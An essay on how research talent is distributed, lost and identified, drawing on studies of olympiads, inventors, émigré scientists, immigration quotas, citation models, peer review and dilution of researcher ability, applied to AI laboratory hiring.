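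If contestants from poorer countries had published as much and been cited as often as equally high scorers from rich ones, the whole group would have produced 10% more papers and received 17% more citations. That gain is modest, but these contestants had already overcome most of the obstacles. The larger loss is probably among teenagers who never get to the contest. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but won 64% of the gold medals, about ten times as many per person as everywhere else. If the whole world produced teenagers of that standard at the rich countries' rate, there would be about four times as many. This estimate is too high, because a large country like India can't send more contestants than a small one like Belgium. Even doubling the pool, however, would roughly double the number of exceptional people in it, while improving the single best much less.

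### Children who never consider inventing

Rich countries also miss talent at home. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked patents to tax records and found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half. Mathematics scores at about age eight predicted who would invent but accounted for less than a third of the gap between rich and poor. Among children with equally high scores, those from rich families were still much more likely to obtain a patent.

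Growing up around inventors seems to be part of the explanation. Children whose families moved to an inventive area when they were young were more likely to invent, and children tended to patent in the technologies that people around them worked on. Girls were more likely to patent in a technology if more women in the area did, but not if more men did. Good schools alone would not produce such a specific pattern.

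Some of the poor children who never became inventors would probably have been very good ones. Bell and colleagues found that poor children are just as underrepresented among the inventors of highly cited patents as among inventors in general. If the missing inventors would all have been mediocre, the gap would be smaller for highly cited patents. It is harder to say how many would have been very good, since a mathematics test at age eight is a crude measure of inventive ability.

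A laboratory can't reach these people by advertising more jobs, because they left the path to research in childhood. There could be thousands of potential stars outside the field even if the next hundred applicants are no better than the current staff.

### Whether finance takes the ablest

Other able people could do research but choose better-paid careers. If banks hire the most able science graduates, AI laboratories might gain star researchers by outbidding the banks.

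Shu (2016), in *Innovating in Science and Engineering or "Cashing In" on Wall Street*, tested this with records of bachelor's graduates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Among science and engineering graduates, a student whose grades were one standard deviation higher was 28% more likely to become an inventor, obtained 40% more patents, and was 44% less likely to start out in finance, where about 9% of these graduates took their first job. Among 462 top performers in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for university students, the winners were less likely to work in finance and more likely to work in research.

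Grades partly reflect effort and interest, so they may understate the ability of students who had already decided on banking. The financial crisis of 2008–09 provides a check because it suddenly removed many of the jobs those students wanted. MIT students in their first year at the peak of the crisis became more likely to major in science or engineering and less likely to choose management or economics. The students who switched, about 3% to 4% of the class, had entered MIT with below-average academic records.

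Those students were marginal entrants and weaker than the students already in science, much as we would expect under near-perfect sorting. But the result applies only to people who have already got into an elite university, not to teenagers who never had that chance. Shu also suggests that if finance diverts talent, it does so mostly when students enter university, before they build the specialised knowledge that research needs.

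### Soviet mathematicians in American departments

For most of the twentieth century, the Soviet government kept its mathematicians largely cut off from the West. The two communities came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. When the Soviet Union collapsed, over 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them went to the United States.

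The newcomers were established stars who had published an average of 17.8 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 6.7 for American mathematicians. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran used the difference in specialisation to estimate the newcomers' effect. Almost nobody had foreseen the collapse, so Americans hadn't chosen their subjects to avoid Soviet competition or to benefit from Soviet ideas. If the newcomers mainly brought useful ideas, Americans in Soviet-style fields should have gained most.

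Americans whose fields overlapped more with those of the Soviets published less. An American whose fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly would have published 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than one whose fields were unrelated to it, a difference equal to a third of the average American's output. Most Americans were far from a perfect match. The quarter with the most overlap also wrote almost a fifth fewer papers that ranked in the top 10% by citations. For papers in the top 1%, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether there was a loss.

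Borjas and Doran also used Americans' earlier careers to predict how much they would publish from 1992 to 1999:

| Group | Predicted papers per year | Actual papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most Soviet-like fields (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least Soviet-like fields (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés | none | 371 |
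| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The difference between the two totals is within the margin of error. In a second calculation, for 1992 to 2008, actual output was slightly above the prediction, but again within the margin of error. The émigrés roughly replaced the papers that Americans no longer wrote.

The number of jobs barely changed, so it would be wrong to conclude that 336 excellent mathematicians are worth nothing. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in PhD-granting mathematics departments grew only from 6,008 to 6,147, and at the 82 leading departments it fell. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in America, and all refused. When the number of jobs is fixed, hiring a star adds the star's output minus the output of whoever would otherwise have had the job.

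Much of the harm fell on young American mathematicians. Among those working in Soviet-style fields, mathematicians who had been publishing for less than ten years were the most likely to stop. Younger mathematicians whose departments hired an émigré were about 10 percentage points more likely to move, typically to universities that published far less. Some of the displaced mathematicians might have become top researchers, though no one could tell at the time.

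Attention was also limited. Mathematicians can read only so many papers and journals have only so many pages, so a good paper may go unnoticed once better ones arrive. Borjas and Doran found larger losses both in countries that received more émigrés and in countries whose mathematicians competed more for space in international journals. The pattern is clearest in the ten largest mathematical communities, which is a small sample. Limited space also makes paper counts a poor measure of the benefit, since better mathematicians can improve what journals publish without increasing the number of papers. Citations were about 4% above the prediction, but the margin of error was larger than that.

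Some Americans gained from the contact. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years until he asked a Soviet visitor from a community that had done a lot of work on such problems. Americans who wrote papers with émigrés avoided the fall in highly cited work that others in their fields suffered, but didn't produce more of it than before. They had chosen their coauthors, so something other than the collaboration may have protected them.

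An AI laboratory can create jobs faster than a mathematics department can. But if computing power is short, experiments are as scarce as faculty posts were in mathematics, and another top researcher's ideas would partly replace a colleague's.

### Chemists who drew others into their fields

An earlier migration had a much more positive result. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics, including about a sixth of the chemists at German and Austrian universities. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) identified 26 émigré chemists who became professionally active in the United States. They compared American patenting in 60 technology classes where these émigrés held patents with patenting in 106 classes where only other German chemists did.

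After 1933, patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the others. The émigrés may have ended up in unusually promising fields, or prejudice may have kept them out of such fields. To allow for this, Moser and colleagues also made an estimate based on what all the dismissed chemists had worked on before 1933, wherever they later went, and found a 71% increase.

Moser and colleagues tracked 210,410 inventors and found that those who already specialised in the émigrés' fields were, if anything, slightly less likely to patent after the dismissals. The increase came from new people. The number of American inventors entering the average émigré class rose from about 116 a year before the dismissals to about 179 a year afterwards, while in the other classes it fell from 175 to 163. About three quarters of the additional entrants had never patented in any of the 166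 classes.

Established American researchers in both mathematics and chemistry therefore gained little from the stars' arrival. But newcomers to chemistry could find work in companies, and nothing like a fixed number of faculty posts limited how many patents they could obtain. This probably explains much of the difference in outcomes between the two fields.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimate shrinks most when it accounts for each class's earlier trend. Younger German chemists arrived at the same time and worked in the same fields, so the effect can't all be attributed to the 26 professors. Some entrants may have moved from other kinds of engineering, in which case the gain to American invention as a whole was smaller.

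The émigrés were established scientists, so their arrival doesn't test whether a wider pool contains more exceptional people. But it does suggest that stars can widen the pool by attracting others. Stars in evolutionary biology attracted recruits to their departments mostly from other universities, but many of the entrants to chemistry appear to have been new to the field.

### Closing the border

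In the 1920s, the United States introduced immigration quotas that sharply cut arrivals from Eastern and Southern Europe. The quotas were based on country of birth rather than ability, so they could exclude future stars along with everyone else.

The law exempted scientists and students, but Moser, Parsa and San (2025) found in *Immigration and Innovation* that the quotas still discouraged scientists born in those regions from studying and working in the United States. They used biographies of more than 80,000 American scientists. In an earlier version of the study, *Immigration, Science and Invention*, Moser and San (2019) estimated that about 1,170 such scientists were missing from American science by the 1950s. That is about 1.5% of the number in the biographies, and some of the missing scientists presumably did their research in other countries.

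The quotas may have kept out people who would have made major advances. Cornejo-Costas and Morrison found that patenting, including breakthrough patenting, fell sharply in the counties and technologies that the quotas affected most. If the quotas had kept out only people of ordinary ability, breakthrough patents should have fallen less, unless those people were helping others make breakthroughs.

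Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025) found that patenting fell by 11% among inventors exposed to larger declines in immigration, and by 15% in counties exposed to larger declines. Most of these immigrants weren't researchers, but unlike the Soviet mathematicians, they seem to have raised the output of people who were already inventing. The study also found that invention fell more at firms that depended on large workplaces, which suggests that a bigger workforce had supported invention by letting people divide up the work and by making new machinery worthwhile.

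The quotas reduced the number of scientists and ordinary workers at the same time, so we can't tell from the fall in patents how much of the loss came from missing star scientists. The fall in the number of scientists is easier to interpret. Fewer came even though scientists and students were formally exempt, which is a warning for any country that restricts immigration while hoping to keep attracting AI researchers.

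## Whether future stars can be identified, and what that means for hiring

A laboratory looks at a record, a test or a proposal before rejecting an applicant, whereas an immigration quota keeps people out without anyone judging their work. How many future stars the laboratory turns away depends on how well these predict later research. Citation records are the best place to start because we can use them to compare thousands of scientists' early papers with their work decades later.

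### Lucky papers and a stable personal factor

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. Each physicist's most-cited paper, judged by citations in its first ten years, was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale forced him to retire.

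This could mean that citations are a lottery and that prolific scientists simply hold more tickets. Sinatra and colleagues tested a model in which every paper by every physicist draws its citations from the same distribution. It didn't fit. Physicists with a very highly cited paper usually had a consistent record of well-cited ones, which the lottery couldn't explain. They replaced it with this:

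citations to a paper = Q × p

Here p is the luck of the project, drawn afresh for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. Q is the scientist's own factor, which stays constant through a career. For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, chance could explain the difference in Q between the first and second halves of their careers.

Both factors are roughly lognormal. The variance of log p is 0.93 and the variance of log Q is 0.21, so Q accounts for only 18% of the variation between single papers. But luck averages out over many papers. If an employer estimates log Q from n papers, the squared correlation between the estimate and the true value is 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93/n):

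| Papers used | Correlation between estimated and true log Q |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.90 |

Differences in Q matter a lot by the end of a career. After 100 papers, a physicist with a Q of 1.2 (near the bottom 5%) can expect their most-cited paper to have about 30 citations, while one with a Q of 10 (about one in 700) can expect 250. Writing twice as many papers would raise that expected count by seven for the first physicist and by more than 50 for the second. If Q measures ability, a laboratory gains most by helping its high-Q researchers do more.

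The predictions are useful but far from exact. When Q was estimated from the first 20 papers, 71% of physicists had an h-index after 40 papers within two standard deviations of the forecast. (A scientist has an h-index of 15 if 15 of their papers have at least 15 citations each.) Daniel and Todd point out that about 40% of physicists with more than 70 papers fell outside that range. They also note that the h-index counts citations to papers already written, which are easier to forecast than future work. Nobel Prizes are a better test in that respect. Ranking physicists by Q identified the laureates better than ranking them by total citations or h-index, and ranking them by number of papers did worst.

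An AI laboratory can't use this method on a young applicant. It counts the citations each paper receives in the ten years after publication, so estimating Q from someone's first six years of work takes sixteen years. The physicists had also stayed in research for decades, so the data can't show how well early papers would have ranked people who left the field.

Q also isn't necessarily a measure of talent. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that it could reflect a scientist's education, institution or field, and that the mathematics would be the same if it did. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that chance could produce the pattern. In the type of model it uses, scientists pick a few papers at random, cite them, and copy some of their references, so papers that already have citations collect more. If so, hiring someone for a high Q might bring a laboratory a well-known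 name without improving its research.

### Hot streaks

A constant Q also doesn't explain why a scientist's three most-cited papers tend to come close together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied 20,040 scientists in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*. Each of a scientist's top three papers fell at a random point in the sequence of their work, as before, but the top two were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance.

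Liu and colleagues explain this with streaks, periods when a scientist's typical impact jumps to a higher level, stays there and then drops back. About 90% of the scientists had at least one streak, and 68% of those had only one. A streak was equally likely to start at any point in a scientist's sequence of papers, and its median length was 4.8 years, about a fifth of a career. Scientists' papers were better cited during a streak, but they didn't publish more of them. Scientists with a higher normal level of impact also reached a higher level during their streaks, so lasting differences between people remained.

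This makes it risky to hire someone because of recent success. An employer who notices a 4.8-year streak at a random moment will get 2.4 more years of it on average, and less if the employer waits for citations to build up. After that, the researcher returns to their normal level, but their salary may not fall. Employers can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting someone whose streak hasn't started.

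Nobody knows what causes the streaks. Liu and colleagues tested whether impact faded gradually, as it might after a single groundbreaking idea, or rose and fell gradually, as it might with a fruitful collaboration. Neither pattern fitted the data, and they suspect a mixture of causes. If collaboration is one of them, a laboratory that hires only one member of a successful pair could end that researcher's streak.

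### How unequal people look in advance

Daniel and Todd used the fitted physics model to compare the inequality of past results with the inequality of what could be predicted:

| Quantity | Share of the total held by the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Luck on a single paper | 8.7% |
| Citations over a whole career | 7.2% |
| Papers written over a whole career | 4.0% |
| Q | 3.1% |

By this measure, Q is less unequal than the output of cooks (3.7%). But a scientist's expected career citations depend on Q multiplied by the number of papers, and physicists with a higher Q write somewhat more papers. In predictions based on both numbers, the top 1% would account for about 7.0% of career citations, almost the same as their share of actual citations. Luck on individual papers therefore explains very little of the inequality between whole careers. An employer, though, has to decide whom to hire before it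 knows either number.

Daniel and Todd attribute the differences in career totals mainly to Q. The fitted figures don't support this, because the total is proportional to both Q and the number of papers, and the number of papers varies more.

They consider science the clearest case of predictably unequal performance, partly because of the olympiad scores described earlier. For most jobs, researchers disagree about how well even the best-studied predictor, general mental ability, predicts performance. From broadly the same data, one meta-analysis estimated the correlation at 0.51 and another at 0.22. A later one estimated it at 0.65. The correlation for conscientiousness is about 0.2.

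80,000 Hours points out that small differences between people can still matter a great deal when a project fails if any step goes wrong. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82% of 20-step projects, compared with only 36% for someone who gets each step right 95% of the time. An employer who could measure this difference in reliability could predict a large difference in output.

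80,000 Hours suggests that moving from the 80th percentile of a field such as research to the 90th or 95th could make a person's expected output several times higher. That would require a distribution with a very heavy tail. A person at the 95th percentile has 2.2 times the ability of someone at the 80th if the log standard deviation of ability is 1, and only 1.4 times if ability varies as much as Q does.

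Predictors that work for most people may also fail for the very best. Gullich, Barth and colleagues (2025) note that research on how people acquire exceptional skill has mostly followed young and sub-elite performers. Early success predicts later success in those groups, but that is weak evidence about who will reach the top of a field.

### Expert judgement of proposals

Employers don't have to rely on records, because experts can also judge what a person proposes to do. The largest test of this is an analysis of more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH review panels give each application a percentile score, with 0 the best. Among grants to applicants with similar records, those with scores about ten points worse had 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations, so the panels knew something that wasn't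 in the applicants' CVs.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, replied that this was the wrong comparison. The NIH now rarely funds anything that scores worse than 20, so panels need to tell good applications from slightly better ones. Among the 102,740 grants that scored 20 or better, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If you picked one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that panels could identify the top 20% of applications and draw lots among them.

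Part of this weakness is unavoidable. Any signal looks worse among only the people or projects that did well on it, because their scores vary less. If a score has a correlation of 0.6 with quality among all applicants, and both are normally distributed, the correlation within the top fifth is only about 0.33. The correlation of about 0.09 that Fang and colleagues found would correspond to roughly 0.2 among all applicants.

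A signal that explains little of the variation can still be worth using. In the same data, each one-point improvement in score was associated with 9.6 more citations, so a ten-point improvement was associated with 96 more. The average grant in the full set received 291. Some of that gap may reflect changes over time in citation habits and in competition for grants. The scores were most informative at the top. Fang and colleagues found that grants scoring 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, and the earlier analysis also found the steepest relationship among the best scores. Panels may be able to spot a few outstanding proposals even if they can't rank the merely good ones. Neither analysis could show what the rejected applicants would have achieved.

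*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a smaller, more recent test in AI research. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the pair they hadn't talked to.

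| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Those held with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The final set of 92 clear-cut comparisons | 77% |

Discussion raised agreement only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where researchers said they were strongly confident, not overall. The final set kept only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, so its 77% agreement rate applies to easy cases. The best AI model in the August 2026 test, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

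Low agreement is compatible with some skill. If two judges each pick the better proposal with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 53% would then mean that each is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% would mean 80%. But judges who share the same mistaken assumptions can agree often and still be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals, so Baig and colleagues can't tell whether agreement reflects skill or shared mistakes. The proposals also all came from one model, and researchers might find it easier to choose between ideas from different people.

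If research taste is what makes a star, as Epoch AI argues, these results suggest that it may be hard to hire for. Experienced researchers often can't agree on which of two proposals is better, so they may find it just as hard to agree on whose judgement to trust.

### A hiring test for research taste

MATS, an AI safety fellowship, tried to measure research taste directly. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and it made about 120 offers. Some applicants for empirical research took an optional test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Mentors then reviewed the applicants and ranked those they wanted.

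MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the test scores of 393 applicants with the mentors' choices. In random pairs of one applicant whom a mentor ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant had the better score 63% of the time. A composite score for research skills, technical ability and soft skills did about as well, at 62%.

| Grade on the test | Applicants | Share whom mentors ranked |
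|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Cheated with AI tools | 24 | 12% |

The test scores and the composite were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03), so using both should work better than using either alone. If they are independent, together they would put the ranked applicant ahead about 68% of the time.

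A figure of 63% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3 between the test and the mentors' underlying opinions. The test's correlation with research ability could be different. If mentors' opinions had a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of someone's later research, and the test measured only what mentors also notice, the test's correlation with that research would be 0.15. It could also be higher than 0.3 if the test measures something that mentors miss.

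The mentors may also have relied on the test, which would explain some of the relationship. MATS notes that they disregarded the high scores of applicants who had cheated, which suggests that they could see the scores. Applicants who chose to take the test were also stronger on average than those who didn't, and MATS thinks this makes the test look better than it would if everyone had taken it.

Even a perfect forecast of the rankings would not identify who will make a breakthrough. Mentors choose people who suit their projects and can contribute within a few months, and the applicant with the most original ideas may not be one of them. To test whether the rankings predict breakthroughs, MATS would have to follow the applicants for years, including those it rejected.

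### When employers can see the record

Sometimes evidence of ability exists but employers can't easily find it. In *Measuring Science*, Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger (2024) studied the introduction of the first citation database, which let departments look up how often other scientists had cited someone. For technical reasons, the database covered only certain journals and years, so employers could see some of a scientist's citations and not others, more or less by chance. If the database influenced hiring, the visible citations should be better than the invisible ones at predicting where a scientist worked.

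The database helped departments learn about scientists who were far away or worked on unfamiliar subjects, and highly cited scientists became more likely to work in highly ranked departments. Hager and colleagues found that minority scientists and "hidden stars", highly cited scientists in lower-ranked departments, gained the most.

A department could therefore get more stars even if the pool of scientists didn't grow. The gain to science as a whole is less clear, since hidden stars were already doing research and another department lost them. The study is also about people who already had citations, so better records would help less in identifying a promising teenager or new graduate.

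For AI companies, this suggests looking for good work outside the usual universities and laboratories. Code and competition results can help. But if a company keeps its best work secret, its competitors can't see who did it and have to rely on reputation, much as departments did before the database.

### Choosing ten people from 1,000

To see how these correlations affect hiring, suppose a laboratory has 1,000 applicants for ten places and ranks them by a signal that has correlation ρ with log ability. Assume also that ability is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1. The top ten score about 2.65 standard deviations above average on the signal, so their typical ability is about e^(2.65ρ) times that of the median applicant.

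| Correlation of the signal with log ability | Typical ability of the ten hires (median applicant = 1) | Average ability of the ten hires (average applicant = 1) | How many of the ten most able applicants it hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 14 | 9.2 | 10 |

Even a weak signal doubles the average ability of the people hired, but it is still bad at finding stars. At a correlation of 0.3, the laboratory has only about an 8% chance of hiring the single best applicant. At 0.6, which is near the top of the range of estimates for mental ability tests, the laboratory still rejects about eight of the ten best applicants.

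Selection is worth less when people differ less. If ability varied only as much as Q does among the physicists, the ten hires would typically be 1.4, 2.1 or 3.4 times as able as the median applicant, instead of 2.2, 5 or 14 times.

### Few hires, many hires or a trial

How many people to hire depends on how quickly expected ability falls as the laboratory moves down its list. For an applicant who is z standard deviations above average on the signal, it is:

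expected ability = e^(ρz + (1 − ρ²)/2)

The tenth person on the list has a z of about 2.33 and the hundredth about 1.28. If the signal is perfect, the hundredth applicant is only 35% as able as the tenth, compared with 53% at a correlation of 0.6 and 73% at 0.3. So a laboratory that judges applicants accurately may have good reason to stop after ten, but one that judges them badly has much less reason to stop there. If its tenth applicant is well worth the cost, its hundredth probably is too.

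But if each new researcher needs scarce computing power, the laboratory should hire few people, even if it isn't sure they are the right ones.

The laboratory could instead take on 100 people for a year and keep the best ten. Suppose the trial gives a second, independent signal with a correlation of 0.6. In the physics model, three papers would reveal Q about that well. A laboratory that had to wait for citations would learn nothing in a year, but colleagues' opinions and experimental results arrive sooner.

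| Correlation of the first signal | Typical ability if the laboratory hires ten outright | Typical ability of the ten it keeps after a trial of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 14 | 14 |

The trial doubles typical ability when the first signal is weak and adds nothing when it is perfect. Whether it is worth running depends on the cost of the other 90 places. Suppose the first signal has a correlation of 0.3 and each place costs twice the value of an average applicant's work per year. Ten people hired outright are each worth 2.1 average applicants, so together they produce a yearly surplus of about one average applicant's work. The 100 people on trial are each worth only 1.6 on average, so the trial year loses about 37. The ten who stay are worth 3.8 each, producing a surplus of 18 a year. The trial's total surplus overtakes that of hiring ten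 people outright in the third year after the trial ends.

A trial is therefore a poor choice if people leave quickly, if a competitor hires the best ones as soon as the trial identifies them, or if newcomers take up a lot of senior researchers' time. But if a place costs less than the work of 1.6 average applicants is worth, the trial recovers its cost in the first year. Cheaper tests can replace part of a trial, and MATS's test is an attempt at one. Fellowships are also a kind of trial for the laboratories that later hire from them.

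### The cost of a missed star

In this example, the ten most able applicants are each worth about nine average applicants. When a laboratory with a signal of 0.3 rejects one of them, it instead hires someone it expects to be worth about two. It therefore loses the work of about seven average applicants for every year the star would have stayed.

A disappointing hire is usually a smaller loss. Someone of median ability is worth 0.6 of an average applicant, so at the same price per place the laboratory loses the value of 1.4 average applicants a year until that person leaves. One year of a star's work would make up for about five such mistakes. This favours taking chances on applicants who might be exceptional over safe ones with the same expected output, provided the laboratory can keep those who succeed and let the others go. If a weak researcher actively harms a team, as Zuckerberg believes,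 the losses from taking chances are larger.

When a laboratory rejects someone, the field loses much less if a competitor hires them than if nobody does and they give up research. People are most likely to give up early in their careers, when there are few papers to judge them by. Sinatra and colleagues found that physicists whose first ten papers did well were slightly more likely to stay in academia. Since luck largely determines how well any one paper does, some people with a high Q have probably left because their first few projects went badly.

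## Whether average ability fell as research grew: earnings data and the returns to effort

The United States had about six times as many researchers in 2017 as in 1960, but productivity (what the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) was growing at about the same rate or slightly more slowly. If the new researchers had been as useful as the old ones, and ideas had stayed equally easy to find, productivity should have grown several times as fast.

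Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found a similar pattern across industries, products and firms. They split growth into two parts:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each one contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas are getting harder to find, but researchers may also be less able on average. If chip researchers were on average half as able as in the 1970s, 18 times as many of them would supply only nine times the ability. That would explain about a quarter of the decline in each researcher's contribution, measured in logarithms.

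### What "effective researchers" leaves out

Bloom and colleagues partly adjust for ability. For the economy as a whole, they divide spending on research by the average pay of men with at least a bachelor's degree. A scientist who earns twice as much as the average graduate therefore counts as two researchers.

The average graduate's ability may have fallen too, in which case dividing research spending by graduates' average pay would hide the fall among researchers. Suppose a country starts with 100 researchers who earn $100,000 each, the same as other graduates. It ends up with 600, but they and the other graduates are only half as able as before, so they all earn $50,000. Research spending has risen from $10 million to $30 million. Dividing by average pay gives 100 researchers at the start and 600 at the end, although the 600 supply only as much ability as 300 of the original ones.

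Ekerdt and Wu make this objection formally. To measure effective research labour, we have to divide spending by the price of a fixed amount of ability, and we can't work out that price from average pay unless we already know how able the researchers are. In practice, the effective number of researchers in Bloom and colleagues' data has risen at about the same rate as Ekerdt and Wu's plain headcount.

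Some of the industry studies don't use pay at all. The OECD notes that for health, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by the number of scientific articles or clinical trials. That measure also misses dilution, because an article by a weak scientist counts as much as one by a strong scientist.

### Choosing research over other work

A growing field may not have to take weaker people. Suppose one person could earn $90,000 in research and $80,000 in management, while another, who is more than twice as good at research, could earn $200,000 in research and $250,000 in management. The first will choose research and the second will choose management. If research pay rises by 30%, the second person switches to research, and average ability there goes up.

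In what economists call a Roy model, people choose the job in which they have a comparative advantage, meaning the one that pays them most given their abilities, even if others in that job are better at it. Expanding research lowers researchers' average ability only if the people close to switching into it are weaker than the average researcher.

In Ekerdt and Wu's version, each person has three abilities. One is useful in any graduate job, one only in research and one only in other graduate work. People first decide whether college is worth the cost, then choose between research and other graduate jobs. They also care about things other than pay, so the model allows for scientists who accept less money to do research.

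The data come from US censuses and from a national survey that asks college graduates what they mainly do at work. Ekerdt and Wu count someone as a researcher if they work in a science, engineering or related occupation and their main activity is research or development. Job titles alone would have misled them, because in a third of science and engineering occupations, fewer than 40% of people mainly do research.

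### What movers earn

Some people answered the survey more than once, so Ekerdt and Wu could see who moved between research and other graduate jobs. They assume that the people who moved were close to indifferent between the two, and so treat them as a sample of marginal researchers. If those who left research earned less than the researchers who stayed, the marginal researcher is weaker than the average one.

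They did earn less, but people about to leave other graduate jobs for research earned *more* than the colleagues they left behind. The table compares the 2024 draft with the supplement that Ekerdt and Wu updated in July 2026.

| | Draft, November 2024 | Supplement, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period for the change in ability | 1960–2017 | 1960–2021 |
| Researchers who left research between surveys | 24.0% | 20.3% |
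| Other graduates who moved into research | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Leavers' pay compared with researchers who stayed | 8% lower | 5% lower |
| Pay of graduates moving into research compared with those who stayed in other jobs | 20% higher | 13% higher |
| Fall in researchers' average ability | 48.9% | 52.6% |

(The supplement's pay gaps allow for sex, race and Hispanic origin. The draft's don't.)

People who leave research aren't a perfect sample of marginal researchers. A bad year can both lower someone's pay and push them out, and some who leave are good scientists on their way to becoming managers. But publication data fit the overall pattern. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that more able scientists have longer publishing careers.

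The pay gap at this margin is small, so if pay tracks ability, a researcher who could easily have taken another graduate job is only 5% to 8% less able than one who stays. This difference is much smaller than the halving in the last row, and it is encouraging for a laboratory recruiting among people who already have degrees and good alternatives.

### Why the fall comes mostly from college

Almost all of the estimated fall in researchers' average ability comes from the earlier decision of whether to go to college. In the 2024 draft, graduates rose from 10.5% of the labour force in 1960 to 37% in 2017, while the share of graduates doing research fell from 5.6% to 3.7%. Research therefore became more selective among graduates. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that this raised average ability slightly, but graduates had become a much less select group.

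How far graduates' average ability falls as colleges expand depends on how widely ability varies. If ability is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1 and colleges admit people strictly in order of ability, expanding from the top 10.5% to the top 37% lowers the average by roughly 47%. With a log standard deviation of 0.5, the fall is about 29%.

Ekerdt and Wu use pay data to estimate how much ability varies. When colleges admit people from further down the ability distribution, graduates become more unequal, and the increase is larger if ability varies more. Between 1960 and 2017, the variance of log pay rose by 0.21 among researchers and 0.24 among other graduates. In a simplified model with only the college decision, selection raises this variance by about 0.125 times the variance of log ability. To produce the observed rise, log ability would need a standard deviation of about 1.35,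 close to their estimate of 1.335.

Effective research labour still grew despite the dilution, because six times as many people with half the average ability supply three times as much of it. The five researchers added for every original one averaged about 40% of the 1960 level of ability, close to the figure for newcomers in the earlier example of perfect sorting.

### Why it is temporary, and what it does to forecasts of growth

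Dilution stops once research's share of the workforce levels off, and in this model the share of people who go to college has to level off too. Average ability doesn't recover after that, but it no longer slows growth.

The parameter φ in the idea production function is different, because its effect on the growth rate never goes away. If technology has been improving at a steady rate and we set the parallelization exponent λ to 1, then:

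1 − φ = growth of effective research labour ÷ growth of technology

In an example from Ekerdt and Wu, technology improves by 1.5% a year. If average researcher ability has not changed, φ is −0.72, which means past discoveries make new ones much harder. Allowing for the fall in ability raises φ to 0.07, which means past discoveries make new ones slightly easier. With the population growing at 1% a year, this change raises predicted long-run income growth from 0.58% to 1.08% a year, a factor of 1.85.

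That multiple is shakier than the fall in ability. It assumes that the number of researchers grew by 2.6% a year, but the draft also says the number rose sixfold in 57 years, which is 3.1% a year. With the higher rate, dilution explains less of the decline in research productivity and the multiple is about 1.6. If we combine a sixfold rise with the newer 52.6% fall in ability, it is about 1.7. (The draft gives the annual fall in ability as 0.86%, which is simply 48.9% divided by 57. The compound rate is about 1.2%, and the 1.85 requires that one.)

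So dilution accounts for roughly 40% of the decline in research productivity since 1960. Most of the rest is still consistent with ideas getting harder to find, but Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Using 45 years of data on US firms, they found that patents per unit of research input rose, while the growth that patents don't explain declined. Average ability could still have fallen, because weaker researchers also cost less, so a field can produce fewer ideas per person but just as many per dollar.

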